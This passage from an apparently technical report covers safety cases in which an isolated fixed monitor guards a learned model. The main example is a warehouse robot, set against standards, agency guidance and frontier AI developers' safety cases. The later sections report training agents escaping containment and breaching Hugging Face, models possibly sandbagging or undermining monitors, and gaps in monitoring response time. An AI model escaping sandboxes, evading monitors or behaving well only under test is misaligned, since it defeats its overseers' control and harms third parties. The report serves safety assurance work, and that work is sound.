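| The rule is sufficient | A proof that 3.81 m of clearance is enough at 2 m/s if people walk at up to 1.6 m/s, scanner calibration, and braking tests on the warehouse floor | Someone runs, or steps out from behind a shelf less than 3.81 m ahead |
| The monitor checks every command | A wiring diagram with a single path to the motors, and tests that send hostile commands through every port | A maintenance port or remote control drives the motors directly |
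| The monitor is isolated | A separate computer with its own scanner connection, and the results of the isolation tests | Both computers use one battery, or the model's update tool can also write to the monitor |
| The monitor's code is correct | A refinement proof, an analysis of the worst-case running time, and tests of the compiled program | The proof stops at the source code, or the formal rule contains a wrong unit |
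| The fallback works | Stopping tests with the heaviest load and with the power cut, and maintenance records | The brakes wear out between inspections, or a hard stop tips the load onto someone |

The first doubt is serious enough to change the design. If a person steps out 2 m ahead and walks toward the robot, the robot is still moving at about 1.5 m/s when they meet, about fifteen times the permitted contact speed. At 1 m/s the robot needs only 1.96 m of clearance, so the monitor could enforce that speed limit wherever a shelf hides people until they are 2 m away. The monitor would need a surveyed map of those places, and the map's accuracy would become part of the evidence for the first claim. The claim would still not cover someone who stumbles out half a metre ahead, and the case should list this exception so that the warehouse can put up a barrier.

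A rule that looks cautious can still be insufficient. In Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, a language model helps to derive a separation rule from ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related controls of machinery. A fixed program then applies the rule while the robot runs:

clearance ≥ v_max × T_stop + 1.5 × d_brake

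Here v_max is the highest relative speed of robot and person, T_stop is the delay before braking, and d_brake is the robot's longest braking distance. With the warehouse robot's figures, the rule gives 3.8 × 0.2 + 1.5 × 1.21, or about 2.6 m, instead of 3.81 m. The person walks 1.76 m while the robot brakes, but the extra half of the braking distance allows for only 0.6 m. The rule may suit a robot arm that stops in a fraction of a second. Huang and colleagues leave engineers to verify the language model's output. Those engineers should analyze the hazard and derive the required distance themselves, because comparing the formula with the standard's wording might not reveal the error.

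Their system also measures the distance with a neural network that detects people in camera images. The first supporting claim would therefore need evidence of how often the network misses a person, including cases where both of the system's redundant computers miss the same person.

### How isolation shortens the argument

Lee and colleagues explain why an argument about a generative model's behaviour is hard to maintain. Developers discover many of its capabilities only after training, its behaviour varies with the prompt, and testers often have no agreed right answer to compare its output with. An outside company may also update the model without notice, so the system's owner cannot freeze the configuration that the assessors approved.

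The robot's case avoids most of this because the guarded model appears in it only through four interface assumptions:

- The motor controller limits acceleration to 1 m/s², whatever the command.
- The model's only path to the motors is the channel that the monitor checks.
- The model cannot use the monitor's processor, memory or power supply.
- The model cannot change the monitor's code, map or updates.

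All four concern the equipment around the model, and none depends on the model's weights. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a written contract for each interface between learned and conventional parts. The contract states the conditions a learned part needs and the properties its outputs should have, such as how well its confidence matches its accuracy. The paper is a research agenda and has no test results. An isolated monitor needs a much shorter contract because it does not rely on the quality of any output.

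When the supplier sends new weights, an engineer checks that the package changes nothing else, repeats the acceleration test and confirms that there are no new connections or permissions. If the four assumptions still hold, the argument that the robot will not strike anyone too hard also holds.

The rate of unnecessary stops still depends on the model, so if sudden stops can injure people, the team needs a supervised trial after every model update. If the team can prove that a stop is harmless with any permitted load, the safety case no longer depends on stops being rare.

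Some of the changes covered in the section on retesting void the argument, such as a new action type or worn brakes. So do three others, even if the robot seems to work as before:

- The monitor begins to trust something that the model reports.
- The supplier's updates start to include the monitor's computer.
- Someone finds a fault in the monitor or a new way around it.

The case should name the person who takes the robot out of service when one of these happens.

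A coding agent's safety case can use the same five claims, but the agent's access to a general shell makes the evidence for complete mediation and correct code much weaker. Installing a plug-in may give the agent a new way to act, so the interface assumptions need checking far more often than they do for the robot.

### What the standards ask

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic systems of this kind, lets designers either treat the ordinary control system as safety-related and develop it to the standard, or keep it independent of the protection system. If they keep it independent, they may not claim that the control system has dangerous failures less often than once in 100,000 hours.

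For the robot, the model and its computer are the control system, and the monitor, scanner and brakes are the protection system. The second option fits well because nobody can currently develop a large generative model to IEC 61508. The limit on the claim also means the safety case can take only modest credit for the model's good behaviour in trials.

| Document | What it asks or describes | What it means for an isolated monitor |
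|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018), a standard for road vehicles | Freedom from interference, meaning that a failure in one part must not spread to another and violate a safety requirement. For software, it considers timing, memory and exchanged information | The designer has to show that the model cannot delay the monitor, overwrite its memory or corrupt its inputs |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report without binding requirements | Classes of AI according to their role in safety, including AI that separation keeps from affecting the safety function | The guarded model can belong to that class if the isolation holds |
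| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a provisional specification for road vehicles | An assurance argument for AI parts, with evidence about data, training and performance | It matters most if the monitor uses a neural network, for example to detect people |
| ASTM F3269 (2021), a standard practice for aircraft | Monitors and recovery functions that keep a complex function within safe bounds | It describes the Simplex design, with the complex function as the guarded model |
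| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, a law due to apply from 20 January 2027 | Assessment by an outside body when machine learning with self-evolving behaviour carries out a safety function | A fixed monitor falls outside this category, but the whole robot still has to meet the law's safety requirements |

Standards bodies revise these documents, so an assessor should confirm the edition before relying on a clause. Two of them apply to cars and one to aircraft, so a warehouse designer can borrow their methods but cannot get a system certified under them. Slagel and colleagues note that NASA has also published guidelines on runtime assurance.

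The Machinery Regulation does not make clear whether "self-evolving behaviour" covers a network that its developer trained and then froze before sale. A designer can avoid this question for the safety function by building that function without machine learning. The regulation separately requires autonomous control systems with self-evolving behaviour to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. A monitor that checks the robot's position against the mapped aisles could supply part of the evidence that the robot meets this requirement.

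Huang and colleagues call their robot system a "path toward" Category 3 and Performance Level d of ISO 13849. In Category 3, a single fault must not disable the safety function, and Level d is the second highest of five reliability levels. An assessor should treat that wording as a design goal, not as proof that a product meets these requirements.

### Guidance from cybersecurity agencies

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance for operators of industrial plants and public utilities. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can produce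 plausible but false information.

An isolated monitor is compatible with this advice because it is fixed and makes the safety decision itself. In a chemical plant, for example, a language model could suggest a higher reactor temperature while a fixed shutdown system kept its own sensor and limit. Letting the language model decide whether to ignore a high reading would go against the advice.

The agencies also advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. This advice is harder to apply to the warehouse robot, because its model sends several commands a second, too many for a person to approve. For AI that actively changes control logic, CISA suggests safety thresholds or separate sensors that trigger human intervention. For the robot, this could mean requiring a person to restart it after repeated emergency stops.

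Operators should also be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and should decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform before they do so. The robot's brakes meet only part of this recommendation, because the warehouse still needs a way to move goods when its robots are stopped. The guidance, which is voluntary, also notes that current international AI standards mostly suit office and business computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

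### Safety cases from frontier AI developers

Companies that train the most capable models have also begun to use the term "safety case". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that these companies should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. That year, Anthropic sketched hypothetical safety cases for a model that might be able to cause a catastrophe. It assumed that developers also could not rule out the model being able to deliberately underperform in tests or undermine monitoring. Good test results from such a model prove little, which is close to the assumption behind an isolated monitor.

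In September 2026, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for training runs that use reinforcement learning. The paper says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

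The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines' three technical parts as alignment training, containment and monitoring. Alignment training aims to make the model behave as intended, for instance by not rewarding it for cheating. Containment restricts what the model can reach, and monitoring looks for misbehaviour. The table sorts the claims such a safety case would need. Its last row comes from Apollo Research, which OpenAI brought in as an outside assessor in November 2026.

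| Claim | Rests on | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A model in training cannot reach the live internet | Separation | A configuration error or a flaw in a shared service |
| Nobody can alter the records of the model's actions | Separation, through write-once storage | An action that the system never records |
| Monitoring detects harmful actions in time | Both, because people must be able to stop the run and the model's activity must reveal the problem | Hidden intentions, or harm that happens before anyone responds |
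| Training does not reward harmful behaviour | The model's behaviour and the quality of the training tasks | A scoring error that nobody notices |
| The model does not try to subvert safeguards | The model's behaviour | A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them |

thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo is assessing whether training encouraged subversion, whether tests bring it out, whether models attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. None of these questions concerns the separation between monitor and model, so even a favourable report would leave the containment claims untested.

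A blocked subversion attempt disproves a claim in the safety case that the model never attempts subversion, but it is consistent with a claim that the monitor stops every attempt. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi would like OpenAI to count attempts as incidents even when safeguards block them. A log of a fixed monitor's refusals would help find such attempts.

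Unlike the isolated monitors in this report, OpenAI's monitoring uses learned components and usually raises an alarm after the model acts. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes, and staff should then pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

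OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its expanded monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would probably have left time to stop them. However, the developers knew about this attack when they expanded the system, so the replay is weak evidence of how it would handle new ones. In September, the system took 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the internet through a network configuration error, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. An agent could upload a confidential file in much less than those 18 minutes.

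OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the Hugging Face incident showed why the company should not rely on sandboxing alone. During training, OpenAI depends more on sandboxing and monitoring because it is less certain of the model's alignment. In deployment, models need wider access to be useful, so the company relies increasingly on alignment and system-level controls. The September guidelines cover only training, where separation is easier to maintain.

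OpenAI's experience is a strong argument against relying only on separation for an agent that can run arbitrary code, because the network, virtual machines and shared services around it are too large for anyone to prove correct. The argument is weaker for the robot's monitor, which guards one narrow channel to the motors.

The guidelines also contain review practices that any safety case could adopt, which 卜's Chinese-language report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes in detail. A second team member looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent, and the training team has to respond. Each senior reviewer can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, and the company must have a plan for pausing all affected runs when a new flaw might invalidate the case. For other developers, the evidence here concerns governance more than separating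 the monitor from the model. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's internal councils review the response when a model reaches an alert threshold.

### An assessor's checklist

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| What harm does the case exclude, and under what conditions? | A top claim with a measurable limit, the site, the permitted loads or data, and a source for the limit |
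| Does the rule prevent that harm at this site? | A derivation by someone who has not seen the existing rule, a proof, and recent measurements of the brakes, floor and scanner, or a review of the file labels |
| By which routes can the model affect the world? | A complete list of connections, including maintenance ports and background processes, with a test for each |
| Can the model alter, delay or bypass the monitor? | Isolation tests with a hostile program in place of the model, and a list of everyone and everything that can update the monitor |
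| Does the running program follow the rule? | A statement of what the proof covers and omits, tests of the compiled program, and a worst-case timing analysis |
| Does the fallback work when other parts fail? | Stopping tests with the monitor halted, the power cut and the heaviest load, or tests that interrupt the agent's file changes |
| Which steps of the argument depend on the model behaving well? | A review that assumes the worst possible output at every step and marks each conclusion that no longer follows |
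| How often does the monitor intervene unnecessarily, and can this cause harm? | A supervised trial with the current model, and tests of what a sudden stop or refusal does |
| Where does the figure for the remaining risk come from? | Separate estimates for the model, monitor, hardware and shared causes, and a second calculation with the monitor ten times worse |
| Which standards does the system meet? | A comparison with each relevant clause, the edition used, and an outside certificate where the law requires one |
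| What would void the case, and who would then stop the system? | A list of such events, a named person with the authority to act, and the record of a practice shutdown |
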